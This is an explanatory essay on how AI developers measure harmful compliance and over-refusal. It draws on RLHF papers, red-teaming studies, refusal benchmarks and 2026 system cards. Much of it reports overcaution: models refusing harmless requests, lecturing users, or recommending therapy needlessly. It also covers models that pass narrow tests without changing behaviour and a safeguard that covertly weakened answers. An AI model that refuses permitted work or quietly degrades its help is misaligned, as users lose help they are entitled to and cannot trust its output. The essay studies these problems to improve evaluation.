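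The likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, even when users asked for abusive text. Annotators had put helpfulness first in the training data, so answers that did what the user wanted tended to earn high rewards. The final evaluation reversed that priority, so OpenAI graded the model partly on something it had not trained it for. Ouyang and colleagues chose to leave refusals for later work. They argued that whether a text is harmful depends on its use, since toxic text can, for example, help build a better toxicity detector. They also call the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

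The comparison with GPT-3 also overstates RLHF's effect on toxicity. Annotators rated the supervised model, from which RLHF started, the least toxic of those they assessed. Its continuations also fit the openings least well, and annotators liked them least, so it may have scored well by writing very short or broken text. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that the RLHF step reduced toxicity.

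InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the paired sentences. When told to be respectful, it scored as more biased because its entropy fell. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which sentences it preferred, and they suggest that the instruction made it more certain of its choices, whether or not those matched a stereotype. The result is therefore only weak evidence that InstructGPT was more prejudiced, but it does not support the claim that RLHF made the model fairer.

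Anthropic's models of the same year also showed mixed results on bias. Bai and colleagues measured how favourably the models wrote about different races and religions, and found that RLHF made them write more favourably about every group but did not remove the differences between groups. If one group's average score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and another's from 0.4 to 0.7, both improve but the gap stays at 0.2, so a developer should report the gap as well as the average.

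### Training for helpfulness alone

Anthropic's experiments provide better evidence on compliance with harmful requests because the company trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. The helpfulness data came from conversations about ordinary tasks, and the harmlessness data came from workers' attempts to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. In the harmlessness data, training favored the less harmful reply. Bai and colleagues found that the models trained on both kinds of data were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than the helpful-only models, and were still very helpful.

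The reward models show how this happens. One trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful reply, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at identifying the more helpful one. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so each of these must have learned something that favors the wrong reply. When a user asks for help with a robbery, for example, the reply with the better plan is more helpful, so a reward model that scores only helpfulness rates it higher.

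Mixing the two kinds of data can solve this if the reward model can distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Suppose three-quarters of the comparisons concern ordinary requests, where annotators prefer an answer to a refusal 90% of the time, and the rest concern dangerous requests, where they prefer the refusal 90% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish the requests learns that answers win 70% of the time, so it scores an answer higher than a refusal by $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, even when the request is dangerous. A model that can distinguish them scores the answer higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, for ordinary requests, and the refusal higher by the same amount for dangerous ones. This may be why Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on both kinds of data at once and depended much less on the proportions of the mixture.

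Anthropic studied attempts at provocation more closely in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Workers made nearly 39,000 attempts on models of three sizes and rated their own success. RLHF-trained models became harder to provoke as they grew, while size made little difference to the other types. The hardest models to provoke generated several answers and showed only those a reward model scored as least harmful, but these answers were often evasive. A low rate of successful attacks therefore doesn't show that a model handles difficult subjects well.

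In experiments for Llama 2 (Touvron et al., 2023), Meta kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and added varying amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples. More safety data removed most of the worst answers to dangerous prompts, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta's own reward models scored both safety and helpfulness, so the scores would not reveal an error that those models shared with the training.

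Touvron and colleagues also had people grade the finished chat models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, roughly a third of which were conversations rather than single requests. Llama 2 broke Meta's guidelines about as often as competing models or less often, and conversations tended to produce more violations. But Meta also wrote the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that the guidelines probably favoured their own models. On a separate test of toxic text about minority groups, the largest model's share of toxic outputs fell from about 25% before fine-tuning to almost zero afterwards. That drop reflects all of the model's fine-tuning, not just RLHF.

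Developers still make helpful-only models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using a helpful-only model to test how well the underlying model could run a covert influence campaign. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. A developer could also measure how much safety training reduces harmful compliance by giving the same harmful requests to the helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart.

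### Harmless-response rates in 2026

The usual measure is now the harmless-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers without giving forbidden help. The rates are very high for single requests. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 97.84% for that model, which Anthropic tested earlier in 2026. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 99.2%.

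Mythos Preview failed on 2.16% of requests, which is 1.4 percentage points higher than the other model's rate of about 0.76% and nearly three times as high. If users sent 100,000 similar requests a day, Mythos Preview would give about 2,160 harmful answers and the other model about 760.

Some of the difference could come from changes to the test, because Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances since its previous system cards. For example, if a model scored 99.24% in each of ten old categories and 84% in a new one, adding the new category would lower its average to 97.85% even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Testing both models on the same set of requests avoids this problem, and with 1,000 requests the margin of error on a difference of this kind is about 1 percentage point.

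More capable Claude models have not steadily improved on tests for harmful outputs. Anthropic reported on September 1, 2026, that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in longer conversations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Neither model often refused harmless requests. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5 performed much like Opus 4.8.

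Longer conversations need their own tests because a grader who sees each message alone may miss a harmful purpose that is clear only from several messages. Developers also need the rate of harmful outputs for each subject, because a single average can hide changes in opposite directions, such as those in Opus 5.5.

These rates also depend on which parts of the product the developer tests. On claude.ai, its chat service, Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Safety instructions in that prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in conversations. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt. A business that builds its own product on the model may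 not use those instructions, so it should test the model with the prompt it will use.

Safety classifiers can block an answer even if the model would have given it. Bai and colleagues showed in 2022 that a separate detector could reject most strange and harmful requests after seeing few or no harmful examples. Anthropic now sells the same model under two names with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a newer pair, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the Mythos version has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. To measure what RLHF contributed, a developer must switch off the classifiers, remove the safety instructions from the prompt, and compare the model just before RLHF with the one just after. To estimate what users will encounter, the developer should keep the classifiers and safety instructions in place.

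### What the tests leave out

A harmless-response rate measures how often answers comply with the developer's policy, not how often they help the user. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm counted only policy violations, which Mowshowitz criticizes in *GPT 5.5*. A cold refusal with a telephone number may pass such a test and still leave a distressed person worse off. Clinicians could grade the same conversations for whether the reply was likely to help.

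Unless the developer weights failures by severity, the rate also counts an answer that repeats a fact from any encyclopaedia the same as one that supplies the missing step in a dangerous plan. Averages are least informative about the most serious subjects, so each of these needs many test requests of its own. Even if a model gives no forbidden help in 300 requests about one kind of weapon, its true failure rate on such requests could be as high as 1%.

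When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can greatly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful, and an AI judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will report a failure rate of about 1.9%, and more than half of the answers it flags will be harmless. People should therefore read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that Claude did most of the evaluation that Anthropic reported for that model. Anthropic still pays people for some of its safety evaluation. AI judges can favour related models, so a judge from another developer is a useful check.

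Tests also stop being informative once every model scores near the top. Mowshowitz argues that a developer whose model does very well on every test for some property must either accept that the model has it or write better tests. Anthropic added harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to reflect new kinds of misuse. Such changes make a test more realistic, but the new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the developer also runs the old model on the new test.

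Most of these tests use requests written for the purpose, and real users behave differently. Determined users can still get harmful answers from current models. Where privacy rules allow, the developer can also sample real conversations to estimate how often harmful answers occur in use.

### Whether safety training carries over

A low rate of harmful compliance on a test has limited value if the model has only learned to recognise that kind of test. RLHF can change behaviour beyond its training examples. InstructGPT's data was more than 96% English and contained little code, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could answer questions about programs and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although it often replied in English. This generalisation is useful for harmless instructions, but it also means that training for helpfulness can make a model more likely to comply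 with dangerous requests that no annotator saw. Training to refuse may not generalise as far.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases resembling a particular test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their behaviour in separate audits did not. Training on material less like the test worked better. When a model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well.

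This may be because a model can pass a narrow set of cases by learning their surface features, whereas to give advice on varied dilemmas it has to work out which considerations matter. The experiments concern misbehaviour by the model itself, so the results may not apply equally to refusing harmful requests. They are still a good reason to distrust a safety score when the training data resembled the test.

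Anthropic has still not solved the problem. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an assessment by researchers who work with the models, not the result of a single experiment, but it agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found.

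Different tests of the same model can also give different impressions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model Anthropic had tested on its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Yet the model's harmless-response rate for single requests had slipped slightly. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a comparison of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only answering. Anthropic ran that comparison without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Opus 5.5 also helped most often with legitimate security work, so it may have become more permissive in general rather than worse at recognising malicious requests. A good score in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act as an agent, so a buyer who plans to use it as one needs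 results from agent tests.

A developer can test how far safety training carries over to subjects it didn't cover by leaving one out. The developer trains one model on comparisons covering every kind of harm, and another on the same number of comparisons but with those about one subject, such as fraud, replaced by others. It then gives both models new requests for help with fraud. If compliance falls from 20% before training to 2% in the first model and 4% in the second, most of the improvement didn't depend on examples of fraud. If the second model still complies with 18% of the requests, the developer should expect similar failures on other subjects its annotators never covered.

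## Measuring refusals of harmless requests

A safety test of only harmful requests can't reveal over-refusal, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect score. In 2023, Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model was asked where to buy a can of coke and replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. To measure how often this happens, a developer must also test the model on requests it should answer, and report both refusal rates.

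### Why both rates are needed

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 9,500 correct refusals and 9,900 mistaken ones, so 51% of its refusals are mistakes, although both rates look good. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the same model makes 950 correct refusals and 9,990 mistaken ones, so 91% of its refusals are mistakes. If 1% of requests are harmful but the model refuses only 0.1% of the harmless ones, 9% of its refusals are mistakes.

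Subtracting one rate from the other gives a single score:

$$J = p_{\text{harmful}} - p_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $p_{\text{harmful}}$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $p_{\text{harmless}}$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The score is Youden's J, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0.

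Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, so it scores 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. Model B refuses 85% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, so it scores 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, A refuses 69% of all requests and B refuses 44%, so anyone who took refusals as a sign of safety would rank A first.

However, using J involves a value judgement. Among the million requests, one percentage point is 100 harmful requests but 9,900 harmless ones, so J gives one harmful answer the same weight as 99 needless refusals. That weighting is probably too strict for rude jokes and much too lenient for nerve agents. Compared with A, model B would answer 1,300 more harmful requests and refuse 366,300 fewer harmless ones. Whether that is better depends on what the 1,300 requests are about, so developers should report both rates for each subject even if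 they also report J.

### How to build a test

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, with 25 questions of each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech, such as making one's wife "explode with laughter". Others apply a violent word to a harmless target or use it in a harmless setting, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft. The rest ask for definitions, historical facts, public information about public figures, private details of fictional characters, or the reasons for discrimination that makes no sense.

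Röttger and colleagues then made 200 harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) became one about killing a person. A model that answers the first and refuses the second must be responding to more than the word "kill". They also varied the wording within each type so that the result wouldn't depend on a model's reaction to one phrase.

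A developer should run such a test with the languages, system prompt and type of input that its product uses. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried four alternative system prompts on 36 biology prompts. Refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the models not made by Anthropic. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that invoking a legal authority made small models more likely to refuse, even though it should make a request look more legitimate. Models that accept speech need their own tests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), the audio model Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

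It also helps to give each prompt to the model several times. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gave six models four more attempts at prompts they had refused once. Each model refused some prompts on some of the new attempts and answered them on others. The number of such prompts ranged from 9 to 144 per model, excluding the clearly harmful ones.

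### How to recognise a refusal

The cheapest grader searches for stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that." This works for models that refuse in fixed wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a list of phrases becomes less reliable over time. Each list also works in only one language, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* had to compile French and German lists from what models wrote in those languages.

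A language model can grade replies with varied wording, but it needs more than two categories. XSTest uses three: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Llama 2 gave a partial refusal when asked how to kill time at the airport. It declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal, then listed ways to pass the time. An unnecessary lecture alongside the answer is much less serious than no answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a grader with five levels, from a direct answer to a reply that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user.

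Graders also draw the line between these categories in different places. If a user asks how to smash a piñata and the model suggests decorating it instead, XSTest counts the reply as a full refusal. The five-level scale could count it as a partial refusal, because that level includes offering a useful alternative. Where graders draw the line can change the measured refusal rate a lot. In Weidener and colleagues' test, models declined or deflected about 20% of harmless biology prompts. The figure rises to about 38% if it includes answers that helped but left out something substantial.

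A grader can also miss refusals of harmful requests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports low refusal rates on harmful prompts for Anthropic's models because the grader counted referrals to support services as engagement, even though those replies didn't give the harmful help.

With clear categories, AI judges can agree closely on what a refusal is. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges from different model families grade the same answers. The over-refusal rates they measured had a correlation of 0.99, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. For one Llama model, one judge found harmful compliance ten times as often as the other. Most disagreements were about answers with disclaimers or indirect help. Answers to harmless requests are therefore easier to grade than answers to harmful ones, which people should check more closely.

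None of these graders measures answer quality. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as a pass, however inaccurate, so a model could pass by giving useless replies.

### The early benchmarks

Röttger and colleagues tested three models, two of them both with and without a system prompt about safety. Two of the researchers labelled all the answers by hand and agreed on 94% to 98% of them.

| Model in XSTest, 2023 | Full refusals of harmless prompts | Partial refusals |
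|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a harmless setting and partially refused the other. Removing the prompt halved its refusals, so the prompt had caused many of them. Meta later stopped recommending that prompt, partly because of these results. Almost all the questions GPT-4 refused were about private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

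A model can score well on harmless prompts simply because it refuses almost nothing. Mistral 7B without a system prompt answered nearly everything, including the most dangerous requests. GPT-4 answered most harmless prompts and refused all but one of the harmful ones, so a model can answer most harmless requests and still refuse most harmful ones.

XSTest is too small to measure refusal rates precisely. Each type has 25 questions, so one refusal changes that type's refusal rate by four percentage points. Even a model that refuses none of the 250 questions could have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.2% on similar questions.

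Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, *OR-Bench*, by generating prompts automatically. They had harmful requests rewritten into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then used several models to filter the results. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models from eight families, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878.

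### Whether safer models must refuse more

A much larger audit in May 2026 seems to contradict that result. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 7.1 million answers from 21 open-weight models, using OR-Bench, XSTest and two collections of text about social groups. On OR-Bench, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. They conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting whether it resists harmful requests.

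This conclusion depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model developed for India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Without it, the published rates for the other 20 models give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, this correlation could also be due to chance. The two studies also measured safety differently. OR-Bench counted refusals of harmful prompts, whereas the audit also accepted safe answers to them.

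The audit is stronger evidence that some models can do well on both measures. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, refused 11.1% and gave harmful answers to 0.3%. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% but gave harmful answers to 29.7%. These are older models, so the numbers don't describe the leading systems of late 2026.

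Model rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama-3-8B refused more often than the European model Teuken on OR-Bench (11.1% against 4.6%) but less often on XSTest (4.2% against 11.1%). A developer therefore can't use one benchmark to show that its model over-refuses less in general.

An average refusal rate can hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a collection of statements about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Given a statement by someone proud of being Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't say anything that might seem discriminatory. Developers should therefore report refusal rates for prompts about different groups as well as different subjects.

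### Health and biology in 2026

General tests contain few specialist questions, which models can refuse far more often. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,920 health prompts on subjects such as drug abuse, self-harm and medical misinformation. On the hardest 1,000 or so, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the highest refusal rate, at 81.1%, followed by GPT-5 at 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 50.1% and Gemini 3 Pro at 46.9%, while Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

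The hard set is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how often people with ordinary health questions get refusals, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5 turned away two-thirds of patients. Zhang and colleagues first gave the prompts to 30 models and put a prompt in the hard set only if at least ten refused it. If the models behave consistently, that rule guarantees an average refusal rate of at least 33%, and the average was about 42%.

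Weidener and colleagues compared risk levels more carefully. Their RefusalBench, which shares its name with a different benchmark, has 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. Each set involves the same kind of work on three proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and the most sensitive, from a toxin or an organism under strict legal controls. If a model refuses only some of the three tasks, the protein is the likely reason. The researchers gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, told the models only that they were helpful research assistants in computational biology, and had three AI judges grade the answers.

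Overall refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help causing harm, which every model should refuse. The scores below are J multiplied by 100.

| Model, May 2026 | Refused, harmless tasks | Refused, sensitive tasks | Score | Refused, openly harmful prompts | Score with those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
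| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 | 100% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 | 100% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 30 | 100% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 | 100% | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 | 100% | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13 | 96.0% | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0 | 1.3% | 1 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but barely distinguished the harmless tasks from the sensitive ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Opus 4.7 and distinguished the two much better. Opus 4.7 also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused every sensitive task, so almost all of Opus 4.7's extra refusals were for harmless ones.

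Gemini's position depends on which prompts count as harmful. It scores 13 if the model should refuse the sensitive tasks, and 92 if it should refuse only the openly harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues prefer the first scoring method because it is harder. But their sensitive tasks describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Refusing such tasks isn't clearly correct, so the second method is at least as informative. Gemini gave partial help in 64% of its answers to the sensitive tasks, and a count of refusals can't show whether it left out the dangerous parts.

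### Why developers report much lower rates

Developers usually describe over-refusal as rare. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that six recent models scored almost perfectly on the classic public tests of over-refusal.

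Such results are compatible with Weidener and colleagues' because the prompts differ. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's harmless requests are about protein design, and that it refuses 77% of those but only 0.1% of the others. Its overall refusal rate is just under 0.5%. The developer can truthfully call that low, although the model will refuse a protein designer about three times in four.

Benchmark writers choose prompts that are likely to cause refusals, and harder prompts produce higher refusal rates. A developer's own test set may include many easy prompts, and it reflects the developer's view of what the model should answer. Readers can't compare 0.5% in a developer's report with 50% in a benchmark unless they know how the prompts were chosen, what they were about and how the grader treated partial help.

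### When a classifier blocks the request

Another reason for the gap is that the model may not be what refuses. A safety classifier can stop a request before the model sees it, and the user may not be able to tell the difference. If a classifier blocks a share $c$ of harmless requests and the model refuses a share $r$ of those that get through, the user loses

$$c + (1-c)\,r$$

With $c$ at 3% and $r$ at 0.5%, the total is about 3.5%. A test of the model alone would find only the 0.5%.

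Weidener and colleagues counted both kinds of block as refusals. Every time Anthropic's models refused an openly harmful prompt, the response was a filtering notice, and 99.8% of the company's refusals in the main test cited safety policy in much the same way. The researchers therefore treat the results as a measure of Anthropic's whole service. Opus 4.7's extra refusals may come from a stricter filter, in which case they are weak evidence about its training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* logged classifier blocks separately, which is the better practice.

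Claude Fable 5 shows how far apart the two rates can be. Anthropic released it in June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. Classifiers checked whether each request involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers using the API got a refusal instead, unless they had turned on the same fallback.

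The classifiers diverted requests in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests diverted was probably lower. For example, if every session has ten requests and each request has a 0.5% chance of being diverted, about 4.9% of sessions will have at least one diverted request. But the diverted requests were mainly about a few subjects. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that the classifiers were diverting routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer.

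*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects independent test results for Fable 5. When classifiers stop Fable 5 from answering, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index went to Opus 4.8. The figure was about 35% on a test of long tasks for AI agents. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting refusals as failures hardly changed its overall score at Vals AI (from 75.1% to 74.9%), but reduced its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.2% to 55.6%. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions in Fable 5's place.

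Mowshowitz defends the arrangement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic wouldn't have released the stronger model without safeguards, so the practical alternative to using the weaker model 5% of the time was using it all the time. This is a fair reply for most users, but less so for a biologist, who would have paid Fable 5's higher price and mostly received answers from Opus 4.8.

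At launch, the safeguard for AI development weakened the model's answers without notifying the user, and only the 319-page system card mentioned it. Counting refusals cannot detect this, because the user still gets an answer. Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, said that invisible safeguards can target requests more narrowly and had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags). To find such a safeguard, a tester would have to compare the quality of the model's answers on the affected subject with and without the safeguard.

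Users can overlook even visible diversions. Fable 5 was withdrawn because of an export ban, and when it returned in July, some users thought it had become less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside tester found that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut diversions of biology questions to another model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5. The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier intervenes, but not what share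 of the remaining diversions affect harmless requests. If diversions fell from 1,000 a day to 150, for example, the number of mistakes among those 150 could be 15 or 140.

Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. It also published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted unrelated tasks. This is the clearest public measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance, though it covers only command-line work.

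The arrangement continued in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on biomedical research or defensive security can apply for Mythos through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Anyone reporting a refusal rate now has to state which version the tester used and what access the user had.

### Whether the harmless prompts are harmless

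A refusal counts as a mistake only if the request was harmless. Most of XSTest's questions are clearly harmless because people wrote them to be. Automatically generated prompts are less certain to be harmless. For Health-ORSC-Bench, the language model Kimi-K2 rewrote 2,306 harmful requests into 39,886 supposedly harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues kept those that at least four of seven moderation models judged harmless, so a prompt that three models judged harmful could remain. Human annotators checked the subjects of 196 of the original requests, but this did not test whether the rewritten versions were safe.

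A few wrong labels can badly distort a hard set, because it consists of prompts that many models refused, and models are most likely to refuse prompts that are really harmful. If 2% of the 31,920 prompts are harmful, that is about 640 prompts. If half of those ended up in the hard set, nearly a third of it would be mislabelled, and a model would be right to refuse those prompts. Qwen-Max's refusal rate of 0.1% might therefore reflect good judgement or a failure to recognise danger. Its refusal rate on harmful health requests would help to tell which.

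In biology, the dispute is partly about policy. Weidener and colleagues consider it harmless to design a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein. Anthropic puts molecular design among the subjects that could help either medicine or weapons, and it deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are very likely harmless. The benchmark can therefore count a refusal as a mistake even when it follows Anthropic's policy.

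A developer can distinguish refusals caused by policy from refusals made in error by asking specialists two questions about each prompt before they see any model's answer. The first is whether a good answer could materially help someone cause harm, and the second is whether the policy allows such an answer. If a prompt is harmless but forbidden, the policy causes the refusal, and improving the model or classifier won't remove it. If it is harmless and allowed, the refusal is an error. Prompts that the specialists disagree about belong in a separate group.

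### How tests go out of date

Fixed tests become less informative as developers learn from them. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that published prompts can end up in training data, and that new models may refuse in situations the old prompts don't cover. A model may then do well on XSTest because it has learned to answer XSTest's questions.

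Pu and colleagues instead generate new prompts aimed at each model's weaknesses. Their OverBench collection has 450,000 samples from 25 models. Targeted prompts reveal problems that a fixed test misses, but they make models harder to compare because each model gets the prompts that are hardest for it. A developer needs a fixed private set to compare versions and a fresh set to look for new problems.

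Where privacy rules allow, real refusals are the best source of new prompts. In the earlier example, a model refused 19,400 of a million requests. A random sample of 500 requests would contain only about ten refusals. If annotators instead sample 500 of the refusals, they can estimate the share that involved harmless requests to within about 4 percentage points. The sample should include requests blocked by classifiers, labeled separately. It will miss requests that people stopped making after earlier refusals, so a developer also has to ask users what they no longer try.

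## Why needless refusals arise and how to reduce them

Some of Anthropic's early RLHF models recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They gave similarly exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, which made them far less useful. A developer who sees a similar problem has to work out which part of the training caused it, because different remedies act on different parts.

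### Why refusing earned so much reward

Bai and colleagues attribute needless refusals to the reward used in training. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognise harmful requests to give it. Being helpful is harder to learn because every request needs a different answer. The reward model's scores fit this explanation, showing that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. On provocative prompts, the trained model's replies scored about as high as the best replies in the comparison data, while on ordinary prompts its scores were still within the usual range.

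Because Anthropic's workers kept choosing the more harmful reply, the data after the first exchange could teach the model what to avoid, but not how to respond well to a risky request. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because annotators can't reward such replies if they never see any.

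In early versions of the experiment, workers who had to provoke the model and also pick the less harmful reply sometimes got confused and recorded the wrong choice. A developer can avoid this by having one person provoke the model and another compare the replies.

Annotators can also reward poor replies because their instructions are vague. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI annotators who preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Clear instructions don't fully solve the problem, though. In the paper's main experiment, annotators had detailed guidelines and months of practice, but a model trained on their judgements still refused about 15% of harmless test requests.

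### Harmless wording as a cue for refusal

The reward explains why a model refuses too often, but not why it refuses some harmless requests and answers others. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the difference comes from wording. Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but the request also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and training makes a refusal more likely after those words too. The researchers call these harmless parts "refusal triggers".

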